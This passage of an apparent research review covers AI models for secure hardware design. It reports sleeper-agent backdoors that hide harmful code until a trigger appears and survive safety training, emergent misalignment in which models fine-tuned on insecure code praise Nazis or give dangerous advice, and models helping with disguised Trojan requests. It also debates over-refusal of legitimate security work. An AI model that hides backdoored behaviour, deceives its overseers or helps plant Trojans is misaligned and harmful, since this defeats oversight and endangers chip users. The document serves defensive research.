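Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible token a raw score called a logit. If $\ell_{\mathrm{full}}$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{key}}$ are the logits from the full and reduced requests, the defence uses

$$\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{key}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\mathrm{full}} - \ell_{\mathrm{key}})$$

where $D$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of logits and $\beta$ is normally 1.5. If the extra words make little difference and $D$ is 0.1, the weight $e^{-\beta D}$ is 0.86, so the model writes almost what it would have written anyway. If they make a large difference and $D$ is 2, the weight falls to 0.05 and the model follows the reduced request. The defender doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of the trigger.

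Yang and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters against three known attacks. Average attack success fell from 89% to 2.2% on VerilogEval, and from 93% to 1.4% on ResBench, a second set of Verilog problems. The 1.4% figure may be slightly too low, because one model's results seem to come from a stronger setting than the default; with the default, the average was 2.6%. The share of working designs generally stayed level or rose, perhaps because the reduced requests were clearer.

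The three defences compare as follows, although the first and last figures come from different attacks and tests:

| Defence | When it acts | What the defender needs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTune, data filtering only | Before training | The training data | From 94–96% to 91–94% |
| SafeTune with paraphrasing | Before training and at each request | The training data and control of requests | From 94–96% to 33–37% |
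| SALAD | After training | The poisoned designs, already identified | Not reported |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | While the model writes | Control over how the model picks tokens | From 89–93% to under 3% |

Semantic Consensus Decoding depends heavily on the assumption that the trigger lies outside the functional requirements. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the defence could disguise a trigger as a functional requirement, and that it might then survive the reduction. They argue that this would be harder to do well, but they don't test it. Discarding the description and keeping only the module's name and ports stopped every attack, but the share of working designs fell from 46% to 17%. Yang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far a trigger can push the model. The proof assumes that $D$ is about as large as the push, which need not be true because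 $D$ averages over every token in the vocabulary.

This defence also conflicts with the ordinary advice to remind a model about security. The small model learns to remove adjectives about security, since an attacker could use one as a trigger. But the SecRTL-Gen results showed that a security reminder can more than double the share of secure designs. If such a reminder changes the code substantially, $D$ is large and the defence suppresses it as it would a trigger. Yang and colleagues measured function and attack success but did not test whether requests for better security still worked. A model that wrote secure code by default would avoid the conflict, so this defence and training against accidental flaws could complement each other.

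### Users who ask for malicious designs

Vulnerability pairs teach a model to answer an ordinary request with secure code. If a user asks for a Trojan, the model also has to recognise that the request is harmful, even when it reads like routine engineering. In *HarmChip*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 general-purpose models on this ability. They covered 120 threats in 16 areas of hardware security and used language models to turn published research on attacks into disguised requests. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models tested, judged whether each reply contained substantive help.

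On the prompts labelled hard, the four most resistant models complied less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash complied with 47% of the requests, and Devstral, a coding model from Mistral, complied with all of them. Newer models were not always safer, but the GPT family improved. In one example, GPT-4.1 wrote a working attack script, while GPT-5.4 refused and suggested defences. HarmChip's results for the best models contradict the claim in Knechtel and colleagues' review that even safety-hardened models have almost no resistance to disguised requests.

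The difficulty labels are puzzling, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 12.5% of the hard prompts but 44% of the easy ones. The hard prompts were supposed to be those that had already worked on the three most resistant of six models, so the best models should have complied with them often. No one compiled or simulated the designs either, so some replies counted as help may have contained code that doesn't work.

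Wang and colleagues also conclude that models refuse too much legitimate security work, but HarmChip gives no refusal rate for such work. All its scored prompts are malicious by design, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The conclusion is plausible, but testing it would take a matching set of harmless requests.

Refusing too much would directly harm hardware security. Xiao and colleagues needed GPT-4.1 to write thousands of Trojans before they could train TrojanLoC, and SafeTune's examples came from ChatGPT-5.1. A model that refused anything to do with Trojans would have prevented both experiments. But a model that always complies is dangerous too. Knechtel and colleagues describe a competition in which people with little hardware expertise used AI agents to insert severe Trojans.

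Training for this case would therefore need pairs of requests as well as pairs of designs. The two requests in a pair might ask for similar technical work, but one would contain signs that the user means to harm somebody else's chip. Wang and colleagues propose data of this kind as future work. Such data can help only when the request or the rest of the conversation contains these signs. If a researcher and an attacker send exactly the same words, training cannot teach the model to tell them apart, and the developer has to rely on other safeguards, such as checking who the user is.

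### A model that misbehaves only under some condition

A backdoor is especially hard to remove if nobody knows what activates it. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), the best-known experiment on this problem, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to hide harmful behaviour, such as writing exploitable code, until a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training.

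The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases, adversarial training made the models recognise their triggers more accurately, which hid the behaviour better and made the models look safe when tested.

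This can happen because the training data allows two solutions. The loss reaches its minimum if the model stops planting flaws altogether, but also if it stops only for the requests that the developers found and trained on. If they found near-misses but never the exact trigger, the second solution teaches the model to tell the two apart. More examples help only if they include the real trigger or change the model's behaviour in general.

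The result has limits as evidence about hardware models. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can persist, not that it arises by itself. The survey also links the experiment to later tests by Apollo Research, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when asked follow-up questions. But those tests concern persistence within a conversation, not through further training. No published experiment appears to have repeated *Sleeper Agents* with a model that writes Verilog.

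Yang and colleagues' later experiments on Verilog backdoors are more directly relevant, and their results are mixed. Without a defence, attack success rose with model size, from 79% at half a billion parameters to 94% at 14 billion, so more capable models may learn hidden behaviour more reliably. Their defence kept average attack success below 5% at every size, but it doesn't remove the backdoor, which would still be there if somebody ran the model without the defence. The defence would also be of little use if the backdoor's trigger were part of the functional specification.

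### Do lessons from accidental flaws carry over?

Training on hardware vulnerabilities protects against a planted flaw if it resembles an accidental one, such as a register that fails to clear its key, because the same training examples apply whatever the motive. But a Trojan that doesn't show up in ordinary tests gives no signal to training that depends on those tests.

Suppose a backdoored model writes eight versions of the encryption module during reinforcement learning, and four of them contain a Trojan that waits for one particular 32-bit value. Even if the testbench tries a million random values, the chance that it hits the right one in any given test run is

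$$1-\left(1-2^{-32}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00023$$

or about 1 in 4,300. All eight designs will almost certainly pass and earn the same reward, so GRPO has no reason to make the infected versions less probable. Preference pairs built from test results have the same blind spot.

Reading the code instead of running it avoids this problem, since a Trojan's logic is in the text whether or not the Trojan is triggered. Knechtel and colleagues describe VeriCWEty, a system that uses nearly the same method as TrojanLoC to find ordinary CWE weaknesses, with a precision of 89%. This suggests that one model's representation of Verilog can reveal both accidental flaws and Trojans. But each system's classifier is trained on its own kind of flaw, and there appears to be no published test of whether one trained on accidental flaws can detect Trojans. Such a test would also need Trojans written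 by an attacker who had studied the classifier. A good score on accidental flaws doesn't show that the classifier would catch these, because engineers don't adapt their mistakes to avoid detection.

The security requirement itself probably carries over best to planted weaknesses. The rule that `key_reg` must be zero whenever the module is idle comes from CWE-226, an entry about ordinary mistakes. A simulation checks the rule only for the inputs it tries, while a formal check that runs to completion covers every possible input, including the secret value that would make a Trojan skip the clearing. This fits Park and colleagues' results, in which formal checks caught planted flaws in key handling far more reliably than Opus 5.5 did.

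A model trained on vulnerability pairs could therefore help against some Trojans by learning to write such rules in addition to secure code. But each rule covers only what it states. A Trojan that leaked the key by another route could still pass the check by emptying `key_reg` on time.

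## Can training on insecure code make a model worse?

Training on insecure code can fail to improve security or can break working programs. Some models trained this way have also started to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues reported this in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

### Bad code and harmful answers

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks. In each one, a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies vulnerable code without a warning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study from OpenAI, reports that the material came from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment.

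The team then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised Nazis, stated falsehoods or gave dangerous medical advice. A news report in The Decoder, *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, puts the rate of such answers at about 20%, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. That figure comes from eight questions the team picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

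The Decoder reports that models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. Two controls help narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment, and neither did one trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. So the harmful answers came from training on examples in which the user asked for normal code and got code with a hidden flaw.

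*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found that the teaching data used as a control can also cause misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on the same data showed near-zero misalignment on the standard questions, but this rose to 7.1% when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, even though the prompt also stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% in the same test. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt.

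### Most open models barely show it

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each open model on secure code and another on insecure code, with two random seeds, and compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentences. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it with one seed, and the smallest of these has 30 billion parameters.

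Most Verilog models, such as FreeV and RTLCoder, are much smaller, so on this evidence training them on insecure code would probably cause little emergent misalignment. But small models aren't immune to it. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they trained scored significantly worse on the same sentences, partly because the sentences are about harm and safety, which bad medical advice directly involves.

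### Why would code affect anything else?

One explanation is that the model learns a character as well as a task. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to look for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment, the most effective of which was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

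Later work supports this in part. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant pattern of activity can be extracted before any harmful training, which would make it a cause and not just a description of the result. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that features for jailbreaks, manipulation and roleplay grew stronger across several models, while those for refusal and being an assistant grew weaker. However, most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to alignment.

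A rival explanation is that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* takes this view after repeating the GPT-4o experiment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-trained model, and the instruction-trained model after further training on insecure code. The base and insecure-code models assigned similar probabilities to a sample harmful answer, while the instruction-trained model assigned it a much lower one.

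The erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI team found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. That version had still been trained to be a helpful assistant, though, and the insecure code may have weakened that training.

Both explanations have to account for the teaching control. Giordani measured how the instruction-trained model's weights would change in response to insecure code with and without the teaching request, and found that the two sets of changes often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. Some of this opposition may come from the calculation. Giordani subtracted a mean before comparing the changes. If it was the mean over both sets, and two equally large sets have average changes $g_1$ and $g_2$, the averages after subtraction are

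$$\frac{g_1-g_2}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{g_2-g_1}{2}$$

These point in exactly opposite directions no matter how similar $g_1$ and $g_2$ were. The comparison still suggests that the request changes what the model learns from identical code, but not that the model learns opposite things.

### Asking for the flaw during training

Inoculation prompting is a remedy based on the same idea as the teaching control. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure Python code with the added line "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When used without that line, the model gave far fewer harmful answers than one trained in the usual way. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini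 fell from about 20% to about 3%. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. This could happen because the fine-tuning loss pushes up the raw score of a target token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises $p$ from 0.3 to 0.95, $1-p$ falls from 0.7 to 0.05, and the push shrinks by the same factor.

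This remedy is seriously limited for secure hardware, because Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. Most of their general malicious behaviour was gone, but a chip designer mainly cares about the insecure code. A prompt that asks for the specific flaw might work better. In a parallel paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues add instructions such as one asking for code that works only on the given test case. They recommend trying several instructions on the model before training and using the one that brings out the bad behaviour most strongly.

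If a training example must have an insecure design as its target answer, the prompt should openly ask for the flaw, so that the model associates the flaw with the request. The advice for secure examples is the reverse, and the developer removes the security reminder before training.

### Other remedies, and what they hide

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the model had learned 93% of the task on average by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide such checkpoints, so for GPT-4o they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

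More good data also helps. The OpenAI team found that 200 benign examples after the insecure code were enough to suppress the misalignment on their test questions. But Dubiński and colleagues show that such tests can miss what remains. They mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat and asked the standard questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to put the answer in a Python string. For GPT-4o, the misalignment rates were:

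| Training data | Plain question | Answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

Training on chat afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. Inoculated models had a similar weakness. Harmless system prompts, including an instruction to be direct and honest, could still bring out misaligned answers.

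A model that writes Verilog works with code nearly all the time, so its normal use is close to the conditions that brought out the hidden behaviour in these tests. Good answers to chat questions would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't have this behaviour.

### Imitated, rejected or explained

These results apply directly to only one of the ways in which training can use an insecure design. Take the leaky key register again:

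| Role of the leaky code | What the model learns to produce | Tests for emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Target to imitate | The leaky code | Several, with Python |
| Rejected answer | The secure code in preference to the leaky code | None directly |
| Object to label or explain | A true statement about the leak | None known |

A security method can accidentally train a model to imitate leaky code. Ordinary Verilog training sets pair plain descriptions with public designs, some of which leak. This superficially resembles the setup in Betley and colleagues' experiment, but the data may be less harmful because it is less consistently bad. When the OpenAI team trained on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained one had become slightly incoherent. SecVecCoder deliberately trains one copy of a model to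 prefer vulnerable code, but then subtracts what that copy learned.

Leaky code should have a different effect when it is used as a rejected answer. SafeCoder's penalty and the preference methods make it less probable, so if imitating it strengthens a malicious persona, rejecting it would more likely weaken that persona. In the nearest experiment, the OpenAI team used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini, with graders that rewarded either incorrect or correct answers, including on insecure code. Rewarding incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. Models rewarded for correct advice mentioned alternative personas in their reasoning much less often than those rewarded for incorrect advice. This fits the prediction, but the models learned from scores on their own answers, not from fixed pairs of designs.

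The protection also depends on correct labels. If somebody swaps the two halves of a pair, or a testbench requires the key to stay in the register, training teaches the model to write the leaky code.

When a model is trained to label or explain a flaw, as in BugWhisperer, the flawed code is in the prompt and the target reply is an honest answer about it. Fine-tuning usually applies the loss only to the reply, so the model doesn't learn to write the flawed code. If a developer mistakenly applied the loss to the whole text, the model would also be trained to reproduce the flaw.

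### Would insecure Verilog have the same effect?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether training on hardware code causes emergent misalignment. The review by Yang and colleagues has a chapter on "alignment" for Verilog models, but it covers security, efficiency, copyright and hallucination, not how a model behaves outside its task.

If Tan and colleagues are right that surprise drives the effect, training on accidental hardware flaws should cause less of it than training on planted ones, because models already leave out many hardware protections. In the earlier example, the model gave the leaky `load` a probability of 0.8, so imitating it would produce a push of only 0.2. A Trojan's trigger might start at a probability of 0.001, which would produce a push of 0.999, and it is also much harder to find an innocent explanation for a Trojan. The greatest risk would come from training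 a large model to insert Trojans in reply to ordinary requests, as poisoned data does. This prediction rests on Python experiments and one proposed mechanism, and small Verilog models might show no effect at all.

### Losing the ability to refuse

Security training can also weaken a model's resistance to misuse without giving it a malicious character. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) built a set of 54,928 instructions and replies about cyber security. Some are harmless, such as hacking competition exercises, and others are malicious, such as phishing campaigns and malware code. They fine-tuned seven open models on the whole set, attacked them with automatically generated prompts in ten risk categories, and scored their security, with 1 meaning fully secure.

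Every model scored lower in every category after training. Llama 3.1 8B became much more vulnerable to prompt injection, where an attacker uses the input to manipulate the model. Its score in that category fell from 0.95 to 0.15, even though its accuracy on 10,000 cyber security questions rose from 71% to 89%.

ElZemity and colleagues say their results don't show how the harmless and malicious examples each contributed to the damage. They didn't train a comparison model on the harmless examples alone, and earlier studies found that even benign fine-tuning can weaken safety. They also trained on the data ten times, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein saw emergent misalignment within a single pass. The ten categories include misinformation and excessive output as well as harmful requests, so the scores don't measure refusals alone.

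Vulnerability pairs need not have this effect, since they contain no replies that help an attacker. Security training can even make a model more likely to refuse. SafeCoder's high scores in one comparison, for example, came largely from refusals. The risk is greater for a data set in which the prompts request Trojans and the replies supply them. Inoculation involves openly requesting the flaw in the prompt, but this also teaches the model to comply with such requests.

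### Who else can use the data?

Attackers as well as defenders can use a collection of hardware flaws. In ElZemity and colleagues' threat model, a skilled attacker fine-tunes an open model on security data using cheap rented processors, then shares it so that people with little experience can use it. If the data consisted of pairs of vulnerable and secure designs, the attacker would only have to swap the labels. SVEN has shown this in software by using the same pairs to train both a secure prefix and a vulnerable one.

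Withholding the data would offer limited protection. MITRE publishes its catalogue with examples, and an attacker could try generating Trojans with GPT-4.1, which wrote thousands of them for TrojanLoC. An attacker also needs access to somebody's design or training data to plant a flaw, and a data set doesn't provide that access.

A model that finds flaws is a more immediate concern, because its user needs only the design's code, which projects such as OpenTitan publish. Designers can fix whatever the model finds before tape-out, but afterwards an attacker with the same model can look for flaws that nobody can remove from chips already sold. Designers therefore gain most if they can run such a model before anyone else.

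## What data and what experiment would answer the question for hardware?

To find out whether training on vulnerabilities makes new hardware designs more secure, researchers would need vulnerability pairs with working tests, a separate set of designs for evaluation, and enough independent designs to tell a real gain from luck. No existing collection supplies all of this, though some supply parts of it.

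### One training record

In SecRTL-Gen, Yang and colleagues store four items for each design: a functional specification, a secure design and two testbenches. That is enough to test a model. Training on pairs also requires an insecure version, a mark on the code that differs, and a note of where everything came from. For the encryption module with the leaky key register, a full record could look like this:

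| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Functional specification | Ports, reset, bus addresses and behaviour; nothing about clearing the key |
| Insecure version | Clears `key_reg` only on reset |
| Secure version | Also clears it on `finish`, `fault` and `abort` |
| Functional testbench | Known keys, data and answers; a cancelled request; a wrong parity bit |
| Security testbench | Reads `key_reg` after completion, error and abort, and expects zero |
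| Weakness | CWE-226, accidental |
| Marked difference | The two added lines, and `load` where the insecure version departs from them |
| Assumption | Firmware does not clear the register |
| Origin and licence | Source project and version, author of each half, terms of use |

The specification is the hardest field to write, because it has to support both testbenches without giving the protection away. Yang and colleagues treat a requirement as given away if it follows from the text, even if the word "security" never appears. "The key register reads as zero after `done`" would therefore spoil the record. A suitable text might be:

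> The module encrypts one 128-bit block per request. Each request includes a key, the key's parity bit and the data. The module puts the result on `data_out` and raises `done`. If the parity bit is wrong, the module stops and raises `error`. If `abort` goes high, the module stops and becomes idle. Software can read the key register over the bus, starting at address 0x10. A low `rst_n` sets all registers to zero.

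The address has to be there so that the security test can find the register in a design that a model has written. The parity bit gives the testbench a way to cause an error from outside. A simulator could force the internal `fault` signal instead, but a generated design may not have a signal with that name. The core of the security test is then short:

```verilog
// Repeated for three endings: completion, error and abort
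start_request(KEY, DATA, ending);
wait_until_idle();
bus_read_key(value);
if (value !== 128'd0) $error("key still readable");
```

The functional testbench should also read the register during a calculation, to catch a design that only hides the key from the bus.

The same record could also cover deliberate flaws if it included a third version of the module, with the Trojan that skips the clearing for one secret data block. Whoever plants the Trojan knows that block and can add it to the security testbench, so the test doesn't depend on finding it by chance.

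### Where could the records come from?

There is little open hardware code to start from. *LASHED* (2025), a study that combines language models with static analysis to find flaws, lists the sizes of four open chip designs. OpenTitan has 359 modules, the chip from the 2021 Hack@DAC competition has 63, and the other two have 76 and 34. Together they have 532 modules and about 224,000 lines of code, and many of the modules have no security function.

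Fu and Guo, in *Constructing Secure Hardware Dataset to Support the Application of Large Language Models*, say that only experienced engineers can write good examples by hand, while random generation produces repetitive, low-quality ones. They propose three less laborious methods: working backwards from existing designs, collecting fixes from version histories, and using formal methods to generate designs that meet stated security properties. Fu and colleagues collected fixes from version histories in *LLM4SecHW*, but did not separate security fixes from ordinary ones.

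The main existing sources compare as follows:

| Source | Size | What it offers | Main defect for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureRAG-RTL* | 14 designs, 14 types of flaw | Flawed code, marked flaw, repair | Very small, no testbenches |
| Vul-FSM | 10,000 designs from 400 circuits, 16 weaknesses | Flawed versions of clean state machines | Small circuits, flaws written by GPT-3.5 |
| OpenTitan | 283 countermeasures in 28 modules | Secure code from a real chip | No insecure versions |
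| TrojanLoC's collection | Over 17,000 infected designs from about 4,000 | Clean and infected code, marked lines | Four Trojan types, all written by GPT-4.1 |
| HardSecBench | 599 Verilog tasks | Specifications, secure code, tests | Written by language models, checked by sample |
| SecRTL-Gen | 98 designs, five families | Specifications, secure code, two testbenches | No insecure versions, and needed for testing |

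*SecureRAG-RTL* uses 14 modules from the Hack@DAC chip to measure how well retrieved CWE information helps models find flaws. Some modules have flaws with known fixes, and the researchers added flaws to others that were clean. The average share of flaws found rose from 14% to 40% across six small models, and from 50% to 90% across six of the strongest models tested. But each module accounts for seven percentage points, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the corrected versions, so a model that called everything flawed could do well. GPT-5 also wrote a vulnerable and a secure snippet for each of 50 CWE entries. These pairs cover more weaknesses, but they are fragments that help with retrieval, and the paper doesn't describe any test of whether they are correct.

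*Empowering Hardware Security with LLM* (Saha, Yahyaei and colleagues, 2024) presents Vul-FSM. Murphy (2025) reports in *Prompt Engineering for Security* that GPT-3.5 inserted weaknesses into state machines with only 3 to 10 states. It succeeded about 82% of the time on the first attempt and 97% within five. If a developer kept every first attempt unchecked, about 1,800 of 10,000 designs would be mislabeled. Saha and colleagues' method therefore includes a check. Success also depends on the flaw. In *LLM for SoC Security* (2023), GPT-3.5 inserted the chosen flaws more than 85% of the time, except when it had to add a state that the circuit can never reach.

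A developer could make pairs in the opposite direction by removing OpenTitan's countermeasures one at a time and keeping each version that still passes the module's functional tests. That would give at most 283 pairs, or about ten per module. The real number would be lower, because many of these countermeasures guard against side channels and injected faults, and a test that works through the ports can't detect them. The other three projects behind SecRTL-Gen have no such list of countermeasures.

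Models also produce insecure designs without being asked to. With the plain prompt in SecRTL-Gen, 76.3% of designs worked and 19.0% passed both testbenches, so about 57% worked but were insecure. Over five models and five runs of 392 tasks, that comes to roughly 5,600 designs. They would make realistic rejected answers because they contain mistakes that current models make. But they all come from the same 98 modules, and training on them would make the benchmark unusable as a test. A developer would do better to collect such failures on HardSecBench's tasks or on new ones.

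Adding another collection may add records without adding variety. Hack@DAC modules appear in *SecureRAG-RTL*, in SecRTL-Gen and in MITRE's own examples, and BugWhisperer's 13 flaws are in the CVA6 processor core, which the Hack@DAC chip also uses. A developer who trained on one of these sets and tested on another could have the same module in both. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (Santana, Gyaase and Zheng, 2026) provides another open set of single-module designs, whose origins would also need to be checked for overlap.

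### Weaknesses that are still missing

Most of these collections contain single modules with flaws visible in the code or at the ports. Three important groups of weaknesses don't fit that form.

*SecureRAG-RTL* includes an example of a side channel, in which a module raises a number to a secret power and updates its result register only when the current bit of the exponent is 1. Every output is correct, but an attacker who measures the chip's power use may be able to read the secret bit by bit. A record for this weakness would need a test that estimates power use, for example by counting how many register bits change in each cycle, and compares runs with different secrets.

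Another group of weaknesses involves faults that an attacker causes, such as a brief voltage drop that flips a bit and moves a state machine into the wrong state. A simulator can flip the bit, but the test then needs access to the design's internal signals. Yang and colleagues leave out both groups because testing for them usually requires such access. They suggest that these weaknesses suit repair tasks better, where the flawed code already exists and the tester knows the signal names.

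The remaining flaws span several modules. Chen and colleagues' write-once lock, which works for ordinary writes but not for another interface, is a small example. In a full chip, each interface may belong to a different module, and each module may be correct by itself. SecRTL-Gen accepts only modules that run without the rest of the chip, so it can't contain such a flaw. A record of one would have to include all the modules involved, the connections between them and a test for the whole system. It would take much more work to write and be much longer for a model to read.

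An experiment on the available data would therefore mainly test whether the training reduces flaws inside a single module. Better results there would be little evidence that it also reduces leaks through power use.

### Checking a pair before training on it

Both versions and both testbenches first have to compile. The designs should also go through a synthesis tool, because some Verilog runs in a simulator but can't become gates.

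The next check is that the two versions differ only in the flaw. Let $o_v(u)$ and $o_s(u)$ be the outputs of the insecure and secure versions for a sequence of inputs $u$. The pair is sound if

$$\forall u \in U_{\mathrm{use}}:\ o_v(u)=o_s(u) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists u \in U_{\mathrm{attack}}:\ o_v(u)\neq o_s(u)$$

where $U_{\mathrm{use}}$ contains all legitimate uses and $U_{\mathrm{attack}}$ the attacks. For the key register, an attack is any sequence that reads the register after a request has ended. An equivalence checker can prove the first condition if an engineer tells it to exclude those reads. The proof should be fairly easy, since the two versions share nearly all their code. The security testbench establishes the second condition by example.

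An equivalence checker can also help test the specification. *LLM-FSM* (2026), a set of 1,000 Verilog problems, reconstructed a state machine from each written description, used the open-source tool Yosys to check that it matched the original, and discarded descriptions that failed. For security data, the rebuilt design should match the original in legitimate use. If it also contains the protection every time, the description may reveal the protection.

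Both versions must then pass the functional testbench, and only the secure one may pass the security testbench. A weak security testbench can still meet these conditions. Yang and colleagues' testbenches exercise 95.84% of the lines in their secure designs on average, but they warn that this doesn't prove that the tests cover every requirement. In the key register, for example, the line `else if (finish || fault || abort)` counts as exercised after a single normal request, even if no test cancels one. A better check is to make three faulty copies, each with one of the three conditions removed, and require the security testbench to reject all of them. The version described earlier, which clears the key one cycle after it arrives, should fail the functional testbench.

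### Keeping copies out of the test

A developer also has to remove near-duplicates. The two halves of a pair are near-duplicates by design, so the developer compares whole records. If two records start from almost the same module, the developer keeps one or puts both on the same side of the split. Comparing syntax trees catches copies with renamed variables, and an equivalence checker can catch some more thorough rewrites.

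Vul-FSM shows how badly a random split would fail. Its 10,000 designs come from 400 circuits, or 25 versions of each on average. If a developer put a random 80% of the designs into training, the chance that a given test design had none of its 24 relatives there would be about

$$0.2^{24} \approx 1.7\times10^{-17}$$

so practically every test design would be a variation on something the model had already seen. Splitting by original circuit avoids this. All versions of the encryption module, in every language and with every flaw, would go either into training or into the test.

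A second split, by weakness, is needed to measure whether the lessons transfer to weaknesses the model wasn't trained on. If CWE-226 is held out, no training record may contain a module that fails to clear a secret, even if the record is labeled with a different CWE. CWE-1239, for instance, describes the same mistake for hardware registers. Because CWE entries overlap, an engineer has to check the records by reading the code.

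### Has the model seen the test already?

Splitting the new data can't remove designs that the model read before the experiment began. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *VeriContaminated*, looked for signs of this in two standard Verilog benchmarks, using two methods. One, called CDD, draws 50 answers to the same problem and flags the problem if the answers are suspiciously alike. The other, Min-K% Prob, looks at the 20% of tokens that the model finds least probable. In text that the model has never seen, some of these should be very improbable. On VerilogEval, the results for five of the twelve models were:

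| Model | Problems flagged by CDD | Problems flagged by Min-K% Prob | Correct designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 99.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 52.6% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 26.9% | 9.6% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2 | 18.0% | 68.0% | 3.9% |

The table doesn't fully support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that contamination explains the strong results of the two GPT models. If GPT-4o had memorised the solutions to every problem, it should have got far more than 60% of them right. Both methods respond to confidence, and a capable model may write a routine counter the same way 50 times without having seen that exact problem. The methods also disagree widely about Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, and the rates depend on the threshold the researchers chose.

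Their other evidence is more direct. They compared the benchmarks' reference solutions with the training sets of two Verilog models, RTLCoder and VeriGen, and found closely matching code. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each training set. In one example, the tuned model reproduced the reference shift register almost exactly, while the original model shifted the bits the wrong way.

Memorisation could raise or lower a model's score on a security test. A model that remembers OpenTitan's published code may reproduce its protections and look secure before any training on vulnerabilities. For a Hack@DAC module, it may remember the buggy version that the organisers published and reproduce the bugs. Either effect would make it harder to compare models. Knechtel and colleagues recommend private test sets that keep changing. For this experiment, engineers could write some new modules after the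 starting model's training data ends and never publish them. If all the models did much better on the public modules than on these, the public scores would be less trustworthy.

### What happens to private designs?

Chip companies have the best data, including real flaws that their engineers found before manufacture, but a model trained on it may reproduce their private designs. In *VeriLeaky*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) measured this risk with 703 modules from their own research projects, about a third of them cryptographic accelerators. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these modules together with RTLCoder's data, then gave it the same instructions as in training. With the worst settings, 46.5% of the generated designs closely resembled the private originals. The test was deliberately pessimistic, because an outsider would rarely know the exact instructions.

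Adding the private modules helped only a little. A design counted as good if a formal tool matched at least 80% of its comparison points with the original. Averaged over 27 combinations of settings, the private modules raised the share of good first attempts by 1.4 percentage points and the chance of at least one good design in ten attempts by 5.4 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also tried logic locking, which rewrites a design so that it works only with a secret key. The tool they used hides constants, conditions and operations behind key bits. Leakage fell by up to 13.8%, but the quality of generated code fell by up to 10.8%, and the effects varied greatly with the settings. Locking would probably suit vulnerability pairs even less, because the repair to the key register consists of a condition, `finish || fault || abort`, and a constant, `128'd0`, both of which locking would hide.

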